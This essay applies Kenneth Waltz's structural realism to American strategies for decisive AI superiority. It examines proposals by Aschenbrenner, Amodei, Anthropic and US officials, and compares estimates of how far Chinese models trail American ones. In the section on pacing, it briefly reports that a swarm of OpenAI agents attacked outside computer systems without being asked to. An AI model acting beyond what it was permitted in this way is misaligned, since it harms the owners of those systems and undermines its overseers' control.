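# Realist objections to national strategies seeking decisive AI superiority

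## What does structural realism say about a state that no other can check?

Structural realism is a theory of international politics that explains much of what states do by two features of the international system: the lack of any authority above states and the number of great powers. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and scholars have argued over it since.

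Waltz, who died before AI became a matter of grand strategy, argued that unbalanced power, meaning power that no other state or group of states can offset, is a potential danger to others whoever holds it. In his view, the holder no longer has rivals to discipline it, and everyone else has to wonder what it will do. Some American officials, AI companies and analysts want the United States, alone or with other democracies, to gain decisive AI superiority, meaning an AI advantage large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals, even nuclear-armed ones. A plan to gain and keep that advantage is a superiority strategy. Much of its appeal lies in who would hold the advantage, which matters much less in Waltz's argument.

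### Anarchy, self-help and balancing

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, so even a calm world could be anarchic. John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions: states are the key actors and live under anarchy, and their primary motive is to survive, which means guarding their sovereignty. Because no higher authority can protect it, each state has to provide for its own safety, by its own efforts or through allies. Waltz called such a world a self-help system.

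In the 1979 book, Waltz compared the effect of anarchy on states to the effect of a market on firms. No firm sets out to create competition, but once many firms sell the same thing, those that ignore their competitors lose money and the survivors copy whatever works. Similarly, a balance of power forms under anarchy even if no state plans or wants one, as long as states wish to survive and those that neglect their strength tend to suffer for it.

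Waltz expected states to engage repeatedly in balancing, which means building up their own strength or allying with others to offset a stronger state. He cites how other states reacted when Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV and Napoleon of France, and Wilhelm II and Hitler of Germany sought dominance.

A realist can accept a country's wanting to be ahead. In Mearsheimer's summary of Waltz, states will aim to be "somewhat more powerful" than their potential rivals. Stephen Walt of Harvard, who belongs to the same school as Waltz, goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *A New U.S. Grand Strategy*. He wants the United States to keep as much hard power as it can, including cutting-edge science and technology, because nobody enforces agreements between states and the balance of power can always shift. A realist can therefore favour an American lead in AI, and object only when the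 lead is meant to be so large that no other state can counter it.

The United States came close to being a state that no other could check in 1991, when the Soviet Union's collapse left it as the only great power, a distribution of power known as unipolarity. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz judged unipolarity the "least durable of international configurations" because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even if it acts with moderation.

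### The argument in premises

Waltz gave the danger of unbalanced power about three pages of the essay and did not number his steps. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. No authority above states can enforce agreements or protect them.
2. States want to survive, so each has to attend to what others could do to it as well as to what they are doing now.
3. Two sorts of limit restrain a state abroad: its own laws, institutions and politics, and the external check of what other states can do in response.
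4. A state with unbalanced power has escaped the external check, and only its internal limits remain.
5. On the first branch of the argument, such a state follows its own impulses. They may be generous ones, but it defines peace and justice to its own liking, and other states may want something else.
6. On the second branch, weaker states cannot know how it will behave in future, even if it behaves with restraint today, and they could not stop it if it changed.
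7. Some of them will therefore build up their strength or ally against it, so far as they are able.
8. Unbalanced power is thus a potential danger to others whoever holds it, and its holder should expect efforts to end it.

The first branch starts from Waltz's sentence about the United States after the Cold War: "In the absence of counterweights, a country's internal impulses prevail". He had the eastward expansion of NATO in mind. He accepted that President Clinton and his advisers meant to nurture young democracies, but he saw no military threat to the new members and attributed much of the momentum to American domestic politics. Clinton gave major speeches on expansion in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many East European voters, and arms manufacturers lobbied for a new market. Waltz thought only an overwhelmingly powerful country could risk alienating Russia in this way.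 His own account complicates the argument, because it describes the Polish and Czech leaders, Lech Walesa and Vaclav Havel, as clamouring to join. At least some weaker states therefore saw American power as protection from a nearer neighbour they feared.

For the second branch, Waltz drew on Immanuel Kant, who held that a more powerful neighbour may injure a weaker country merely by being more powerful. This is plausible because the weaker country can observe its neighbour's present conduct but not the government that will hold the same power in twenty years. Under anarchy, it has nobody to appeal to if that government turns out badly.

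A reply to one branch of the objection can leave the other unanswered. If the leader is well-behaved and will stay so, its own impulses do little harm, but other states cannot know this and may arm anyway. If other states feel no fear, they do not arm, and the leader goes on acting without anyone to make it reconsider. Which danger is greater also depends on how quickly other states can balance against the leader. When they balance quickly, the unchecked period is short and most of the danger comes from their reaction. If they cannot balance, there is less of a contest, but the leader acts on its own impulses for much longer. A superiority strategy that succeeded completely would end the contest and leave the leader permanently unchecked.

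Waltz's 1991 essay *America as a Model for the World?* offers a test of how far one can set aside the character of the state that holds power. The United States and the Soviet Union occupied similar positions during the Cold War, so if position matters most, they should have behaved similarly abroad. Waltz found that they did, more than people usually realise, citing their armament policies and their interventions in other countries. Stephen Walt likewise notes that two utterly different societies both built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, intervened all over the developing world and assembled networks of allies. This is decent evidence that position can override character when two superpowers face each other, but weaker evidence about a superpower with no rival. Rivalry forces both sides into similar responses, and on Waltz's own reasoning, removing that pressure lets internal impulses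 shape a country's conduct, which ought to make its character matter more.

Waltz wrote in the 2000 essay that all governments have their faults, "democracies no doubt fewer than others". But he thought the internal excellence of states was a brittle basis for peace. Even a democracy at peace with other democracies may fight to make the rest of the world democratic, and it decides for itself which governments are the wrong kind.

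Waltz wrote that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others," and in the same paragraph he allowed that the United States acted "with benign intent" while sometimes frightening other countries. This is a claim about risk, so evidence of good intentions does not refute it, and accepting it does not require predicting malice. But Waltz did not quantify the risk or compare it with the risk of a hostile state holding the same power. A supporter of a superiority strategy can therefore accept every premise and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. The argument does rule out the assumption that American leadership removes the danger.

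### The founders' case for checks and balances

Waltz backed the argument with a comparison to domestic politics. The American founders warned against power without checks and balances, and he asked whether unbalanced power is any less dangerous between countries than inside one. He spent two sentences on this comparison, but it is probably the part of the argument that American readers find most persuasive.

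James Madison, defending the proposed constitution in *The Federalist* in 1787 and 1788, observed that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", and he wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. The founders' reasoning held even if the first president was virtuous, because the office would outlast him. This part of the reasoning also applies to relations between states. A foreign ministry judging a dominant United States has to consider future administrations as well as the current one.

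The comparison with constitutional checks and balances fails because states share no constitution. Congress, the president and the courts belong to one legal order that defines their powers, so Congress can refuse a president money without fearing that the president will destroy it. A state can ultimately check another only through its ability to resist or retaliate, which may mean an arms race or a war. Both arrangements are called a "balance", but the good record of the legal one does not show that a standoff between armed states is safe.

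One of Waltz's own sources makes the difficulty worse. He cited Alexander Hamilton's sixth *Federalist* paper. Hamilton doubted there that the thirteen American states could live at peace as separate republics, because history showed "almost as many popular as royal wars". Waltz took this as evidence that democracy does not abolish the effects of anarchy, but Hamilton used it to argue for a union. The founders dealt with anarchy among the states by putting a government over them, so someone could use the same example against Waltz to argue for concentrating power first and then dividing it internally.

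On this view, the United States is already a dominant power with built-in checks. Waltz would not have thought that enough. He wrote that peace depends on both internal and external restraints, and that a state with surplus power is tempted to use it. He gave two examples from the 1980s. The United States mined Nicaraguan waters, then denied the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which it had previously accepted. It also invaded Panama, violating the charter of the Organization of American States, which it had done much to bring about.

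Both events happened while the Soviet Union still existed, so they show how a strong state may treat weak neighbours even when it has a rival, not how losing a rival changes a country. They also support a narrower argument against relying on internal checks, because the American separation of powers mainly protects people who live under it. Nicaraguans had no votes in Congress, and the one court that could hear their government's complaint could not make Washington obey.

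### What Waltz admitted he could not predict

Waltz was confident that a balance of power, once upset, would return, but he would not say when. He explained that his theory dealt with the pressures on states, and that predicting how governments respond to them requires theories about governments. He thought the new balance was emerging slowly for the people living through it but would seem very quick in historical perspective.

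Others expected a balance of power to take a long time to return, or thought its absence might do little harm. William Wohlforth, an American scholar of international relations, argued in 1999 that no state was likely to match the United States in any underlying element of power for many decades. As Nuno Monteiro recounts in *Unrest Assured*, Wohlforth also expected the unipolar world to be peaceful, since American dominance ended the contest for first place and gave Washington reasons to manage security globally. Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) separates two claims that defenders of American primacy often combine, that the United States is too strong for others to balance against and that it is too benevolent for them to want to. The distinction is useful for AI because a state seeking decisive superiority aims to become too strong to balance against, while other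 countries would have to trust that it is benevolent.

Waltz dismissed the idea that the United States was "so nice" that others did not fear it. He argued that balancing was slow because the Cold War, unlike earlier great wars, had not left enough great powers standing to form a new balance. This explanation is plausible, but accepting it means conceding that fear produces a balance only where there are enough great powers to form one.

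Events over the following quarter-century did not clearly vindicate either side. In 2000 Waltz expected the next great powers to be the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, in a more distant future, Russia, and he thought multipolarity was already developing. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, recorded during Donald Trump's second term, the host James Lindsay describes China as a true peer competitor, while Stephen Walt says that Europe is only now getting serious about mobilising its own defences. Walt adds that China spends more on research and development than the United States does, which is hard to reconcile with Wohlforth's "many decades". Yet China's rise is not good evidence that fear of American power produces balancing, because Waltz himself expected China to become a great power through economic growth, "even without trying very hard". Walt gives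 a better reason to think fear played some part. He says that the American project of making the whole world liberal and democratic threatened every government that was neither, and that China, then Russia, began to push back.

Timing matters more with AI than it did in Waltz's theory. His theory succeeds even if a balance of power takes twenty-five years to return, but that would not help a state that lost its independence in the second year.

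Waltz also acknowledged the theory's other gap, which is that states can choose how to respond to structure. "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states," he wrote, and a state stronger than all others is the most free to ignore that pressure, at least in the short run. For example, Waltz expected NATO to dwindle after the Cold War and eventually disappear, but it grew. He attributed his mistake to "an underestimation of America's folly" and kept the theory. A critic may fairly object that this makes the theory hard to disprove, since states that respond to structure are counted as evidence for it, while those that do not are dismissed as foolish. Mearsheimer, a realist himself, concludes that the theory's strength is normative, because it explains how the world should work better than how it has worked so far.

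Waltz also did not hold that every threatened state balances. Some join the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning, and some have too few resources to do anything else. Weak and divided states may fail to combine against a dominant neighbour however much it provokes them, and Waltz thought this had long been true of the Western Hemisphere. A dominant power can also suppress balancing among its friends. In 1991 an American under-secretary of state, Reginald Bartholomew, wrote to European members of NATO to warn them against forming independent positions on defence, and Waltz recounts how the Bush administration quickly quashed plans for a separate European defence identity. He did predict a strong tendency for major states to balance when they have to. He argued that counting how many states bandwagon does not refute this prediction, but such a count also does not show that the major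 states will act in time.

Stephen Walt similarly says that realism in general identifies important tendencies but does not predict exactly what will happen on a given day. Waltz's argument can therefore support a warning that a strategy of AI superiority will frighten capable rivals and leave its winner undisciplined, but it cannot by itself support a forecast that China will sabotage a data centre or catch up.

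### What would have to be true of AI

A powerful new technology does not by itself make Waltz's theory obsolete. He called nuclear weapons the greatest change of their kind in modern history, perhaps in all of history, but still classed them as a change within the international system because states still had to look after themselves. AI would also be a change within the system as long as that remained true. If one country's advantage became so complete that the others stopped providing for their own security at all, the system itself would have changed, and Waltz was clear that the past would no longer be a guide. There would be no more reason to expect states to balance against the strongest power. The worry about a ruler nobody can resist would remain, but it would be a worry about government, like the one the founders had.

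American power around 2000 also fell well short of decisive AI superiority. Waltz counted only five to seven Chinese missiles able to reach almost any American target, but he doubted that Washington would risk several cities on the chance of destroying every missile. Even the world's only great power could not simply impose its will on China. Waltz therefore described a milder imbalance than the one superiority strategies aim for, and whether his argument transfers depends on several assumptions. Some concern the leader's conduct and others the reactions it provokes, so the argument could apply only in part.

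- An AI lead can free its holder from external checks, including retaliation by a second-strike force (nuclear weapons that would survive an attack), and can do so for long enough to matter.
- Other states still have to provide for their own security while the lead is growing, so that the pressures Waltz described continue to act on them.
- The leader's own laws, institutions and good intentions cannot do the work that rivals used to do in restraining it.
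- Rivals recognise the lead and fear it while they can still act, whether by sabotage, by force or by building up strength of their own.
- The reactions of rivals and allies cost the leader more than its advantage brings in.
- The leader cannot bind itself convincingly enough to remove the fear of what it might do later.
- At least one available alternative, such as a balance between several AI powers, is less dangerous than a single leader.

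## Which strategies seek decisive AI superiority, and what do they promise?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the usual term for an irresistible AI lead, "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used it to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination", and asked whether the first project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) might gain one.

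Decisive AI superiority requires the power to force China or Russia to give up, say, an AI programme or a territorial claim, which is a slightly lower bar than the power to govern them.

Bostrom distinguished between having such an advantage and using it. The people running the leading project might dislike taking risks, doubt that their advantage was big enough, or distrust one another, and so leave their rivals alone. Waltz's objection would still apply, because other states would depend on that restraint lasting.

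How long a lead must be to be decisive depends on how fast AI improves. Bostrom reasoned that if the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence took days, a project a few months ahead could complete it before the next project started. If the step took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side.

The kind of lead also matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that one country might have the best model for hard mathematics while another runs AI in more of its factories and vehicles. Neither lead determines who would win a war. Bauschard judges a lead by whether it changes what one side can do to the other, and whether it lasts through the other side's countermeasures and the next model release.

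### Four degrees of ambition

The proposals differ most in how much they would leave a capable rival able to do. They fall roughly into four degrees.

| Advantage sought | What the leader could do | What a capable rival could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Modest lead | Field somewhat better AI, often for only months at a time | Catch up, defend itself and retaliate |
| Commanding lead | Stay well ahead in AI and its uses, and set the terms on which others get access | Deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and compete where AI matters less |
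| Military superiority | Defeat a rival's forces at a cost it would accept, perhaps including nuclear forces | Do some damage, or refuse demands and take the consequences |
| Monopoly | Stop rivals from building comparable AI | Only what the leader permits |

A monopoly is decisive by definition, and military superiority is decisive if it can overcome the rival's nuclear weapons. A commanding lead is harder to classify because it could become military superiority even if no one announced that aim.

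American policy on computer chips had moved up this scale before most of these proposals appeared. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips it must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a lead of a couple of generations, this goal has no point at which a country has reached it and can stop.

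At the other end of the scale, the best-known argument for stopping other projects is based on safety concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that whoever first built a controllable and very powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that kept everyone else from building a lethal one. His example was destroying the world's AI chips, which he gave to show how much power was required, not as his actual plan. He was thinking more of developers than of states, but any state that acquired this ability would hold a monopoly in the sense above.

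### Superiority first and a settlement afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out probably the most explicit superiority strategy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers would compress a decade of AI progress into a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would then speed up weapons research in the same way. A country one to three years ahead at that point, he argued, would have as decisive an edge as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

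He thought the edge might extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, very small drones could sabotage them, and improved missile defences could intercept any remaining missiles. If he is right, a rival could no longer rely on its second-strike force for protection.

Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to take charge of the effort to build superintelligence before the end of the decade. He promised that this would ensure the survival of the free world, which he thought was at risk because a dictator with superintelligence would hold unprecedented power. He also wanted a healthy lead so that American developers would have time to be careful at the most dangerous stage. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and not interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence.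 He expected China to accept because it would already have lost. His plan aims at military superiority and would end in a near-monopoly that the winner promises to use with restraint.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a gentler version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they preferred to stop competing and accept the same deal.

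Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently holding the upper hand. Waltz, however, expected the unipolar period that began around that year not to last. Amodei said that democracies might convert their superiority into a lasting advantage, but he said little about how. He admitted that the plan would be very difficult and would require extraordinarily wise decisions about when to threaten and when to share.

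### The official calls to win the race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It described AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain. The commission also asked for multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked that the Pentagon give the supplies they needed its highest priority rating.

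The recommendation explained how to pursue American leadership in AGI in more detail than what that leadership would mean. It did not specify how large a lead was enough or what the government would do with it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave part of the reasoning to Reuters, saying that countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. The comparison with the Manhattan Project implies more than a modest lead, because that project gave the United States a weapon no other country had. But the commission did not propose stopping a Chinese programme, so its call is best placed somewhere between a commanding lead and military superiority.

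The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a statement by the president that the United States must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It promises that these benefits will bring national security, economic competitiveness and a golden age of human flourishing.

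Most of the plan's measures are more ordinary than that language suggests. They include removing regulations, building data centres and power supply, exporting American hardware and models to allies, and enforcing controls on chip exports to China. The plan contains no programme for disarming a nuclear rival or seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. Its policies are consistent with seeking either a modest or a commanding lead, but the word "unchallenged" describes a country that no other country can check. Foreign governments have to decide whether to judge American intentions by the policies or by the language.

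The administration has since kept the emphasis on dominance. In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the industry to police itself. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms amounted to pressing ahead, and Trump increasingly regards American AI dominance as central to his legacy. Basu also reports that on the same day Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The new term therefore covers ordinary systems too, and the accord's name does not show that Washington has adopted a plan for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

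Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October. But the White House had taken steps after a summit with Xi Jinping to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### A commanding lead with no finish line

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the clearest figure for how far ahead a country should be. It describes two possible worlds. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and China makes up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster.

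Anthropic's plan for reaching its preferred world starts with chips, which it considers the most important ingredient of advanced AI. The US government would stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad and tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. It would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, and promote American AI exports. With less computing power and fewer outputs from American models to copy, Chinese developers would fall further behind.

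The company expects this lead to improve security in several ways. American and allied governments would use better AI to fix the weaknesses that Chinese hackers exploit, and an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression. The lead would attract more countries to the coalition, enlarging the market for American AI and the group of states setting its rules. It would also improve the prospects for safety talks with Beijing. Finally, the company promises that a lead would protect freedom, because it fears that AI could let authoritarian rulers repress people without human enforcers.

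Anthropic expects this competition to continue on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition. It denies that there is a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a moment when victory was clear. If the contest never ends, China stays in it, and as long as China remains a serious competitor, the United States still faces an external check.

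Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Anthropic describes a lead that policymakers can "lock in", a cycle in which the lead and the coalition strengthen each other, and a computing advantage that compounds into a durable lead in AI. If all of that worked, the contest would continue in name only, because one side would keep falling further behind.

A lead of 12 to 24 months is also less modest than it looks. It overlaps with the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought would be decisive, and it approaches the three-year gap that Amodei himself used to illustrate overwhelming power a month later, in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that a country with such a lead in AI could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Neither claim proves that a lead of that length would overcome nuclear deterrence, but a government that believed them could hardly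 regard a two-year American lead as only a commercial advantage.

The June essay expands on the coalition Amodei proposed in 2024. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression, though each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it does not, he says, the democracies will be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay repressive.

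A coalition might answer part of Waltz's objection, since a leader that depends on its partners has to listen to them. How much it has to listen depends on who controls the AI systems. In the future Anthropic prefers in its paper, all the leading AI developers are in the United States, so no other coalition member would have the most advanced AI. Japanese, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives their governments some bargaining power, but none of them could replace the American models.

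A realist could borrow an argument from the same essay. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks and balances on each. He proposes courts, legislatures and limits on autonomous weapons to restrain a democratic government at home, but he proposes a growing imbalance of power between the coalition and the states outside it.

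### From scaling quickly to pacing

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed, and he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar motives could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

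His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give independent evaluators the sort of access employees have. Developers in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

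Amodei wrote in the essay that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Beyond that point, he warned, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps come to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz objects that Amodei offered no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

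Taken literally, the ceiling is a much smaller demand than the military superiority sought in 2024. If American companies were six months ahead and slowed by the full six months, they would finish level with China. The rule would let them use their whole lead for safety and would not require superiority at the end. Amodei, however, wanted to keep the American lead. He argued that coordinated pacing could give developers time without sacrificing it, and he asked Washington to keep withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China. American companies can slow down and stay ahead if these controls slow China at least as much. How much room that leaves for pacing is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks there is enough because the American advantage in computing power is much bigger than its lead of a few months in research.

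In November, Amodei (2026) went further on domestic regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier. His own company showed some restraint too. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he had disclosed a delay in training.

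Amodei's aim towards China changed much less. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted the United States to pursue safety coordination with China without loosening export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to worries about Chinese competition as the view that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Three bills to tighten control of chips and chipmaking equipment would help preserve that advantage.

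Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a domestic slowdown would suffice, because he thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years and the American lead is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback comes close to seeking the smallest sufficient lead, though it also includes efforts to slow China down.

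### Where the realist objection applies

The realist objection applies most clearly to Aschenbrenner's strategy, which seeks the ability to defeat a nuclear-armed rival and lets the winner set the terms of peace. No outside power could then check the winner or hold it to the non-interference he offers. Rivals would also have good reason to fear the strategy before it succeeded. Amodei's 2024 strategy is open to the same objection, although the objection would be weaker if the coalition's members had real power over one another.

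The objection applies more to the Action Plan's declared goal of unchallenged dominance than to its measures. Such dominance is almost exactly what Waltz feared, whereas exporting AI to allies or building power stations need not leave China defenceless. The problem with the commission's proposal is that Congress would be funding a race with no stated limit, so a foreign government would have little reason to assume that the United States planned to stop at a comfortable lead.

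The realist objections apply only partly to Anthropic's paper. The company does not ask for the power to disarm China, and a contest with no finish line would keep some competitive pressure on the United States. But an "overwhelming" and self-reinforcing advantage could still remove that pressure. The lack of a finish line also has a drawback, because China could not expect American efforts to hold it back to stop at any particular date or size of lead.

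The objection about a leader without discipline applies less to Amodei's pacing proposals, because a country that uses its lead to work on safety remains within reach of its rival. The proposals do less to address the rival's fear, because they combine slower development at home with efforts to keep China behind. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". This is weak evidence of fear, since a ministry that wants access to American chips would probably say it whether or not it was afraid. But it does show that a proposal to slow down did not reassure Beijing when it came with a request for tighter controls. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any pacing deal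 that leaves it permanently in second place.

The objection largely doesn't apply to a modest lead, since Waltz himself expected states to want to be somewhat stronger than their rivals. Bauschard defends something like this position, arguing that democracies should keep enough military, economic and technological strength to deter an attack and defend themselves. But it is hard to know whether a lead will stay modest. If AI progresses quickly, a gap of a few months that leaves a rival secure one year might leave it exposed the next, even if the leading government never changed its policy.

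## Could a lead in AI leave one state unchecked?

Whether a few months' lead leaves a rival exposed depends on what the leader can do with those months. An AI lead gives its holder unbalanced power over every other state only if three conditions hold:

- The leader's AI improves faster than rivals can copy it or catch up on their own.
- The leader turns its better AI into military strength that it can actually use.
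- That strength defeats the second-strike forces of nuclear-armed rivals.

The last condition matters only for rivals with nuclear weapons. Waltz called American power unbalanced in 2000, even though Russia could still have destroyed the United States. A country without a nuclear deterrent could be at the leader's mercy long before China was. But superiority strategies are mostly about China, so they need all three conditions to hold.

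To go unchecked, a state leading in AI would need satellites, interceptors and underwater drones in place at the same time. This is difficult because they take years to build, and rivals can keep copying the leader's AI throughout.

### The American lead in models and chips

The most thorough public estimate of the gap comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

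CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

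The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on, though it works for one of the two competing states. The gap also varied widely by subject. The two models finished within three percentage points of each other on three mathematics tests, but on hard cybersecurity challenges, which are closer to what a military would want, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

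China looks much closer on other measures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts it at around 3% by October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure fits the downward trend in Bloomberg's. These percentages can't be converted into a lead in months, and once every model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining gap will look small however much the models differ on other tasks.

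In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described it as close to the frontier at well below premium prices. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed its hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models.

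The trend may have turned in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI, to US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and to steps by OpenAI and Anthropic that made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Even a nine-month lag would roughly match CAISI's estimate from the spring and fall well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic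 wants.

The American advantage in chips is much bigger. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Anthropic, arguing for tighter US export controls, cites a study that projects a ratio of roughly 11 to one if Washington adopts them. It also cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

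A fivefold advantage in computing power has given the United States a lead over China of only about eight months, which is puzzling. Anthropic blames smuggling, overseas computing and distillation, all of which it wants Washington to stop. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) likewise warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore splits Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. If the American part is large, Washington could lengthen the lead by cutting it off. If it is small, doing so would probably add little.

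Some evidence suggests that a substantial part of China's AI progress is homegrown. In June, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that within the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity on a marketplace reflects price as well as ability. Gul also argues that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models, so China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed badly. Anthropic replies that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones, and that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

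### Runaway growth or diffusion

The argument that a lead in AI could keep growing depends on AI doing AI research. A country with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its models. Once the models themselves do much of the research, better models also speed up the next improvements. This is why Anthropic expects a lead in computing power to compound. Segal also raises the possibility that middle powers such as India and Japan might never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

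This process has started, as Amodei's September essay reported. The value of a lead depends heavily on how far the process goes. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts superintelligence, where "even a narrow lead could prove decisive", with AI that stays impressive but uneven, where spreading it through the economy matters more.

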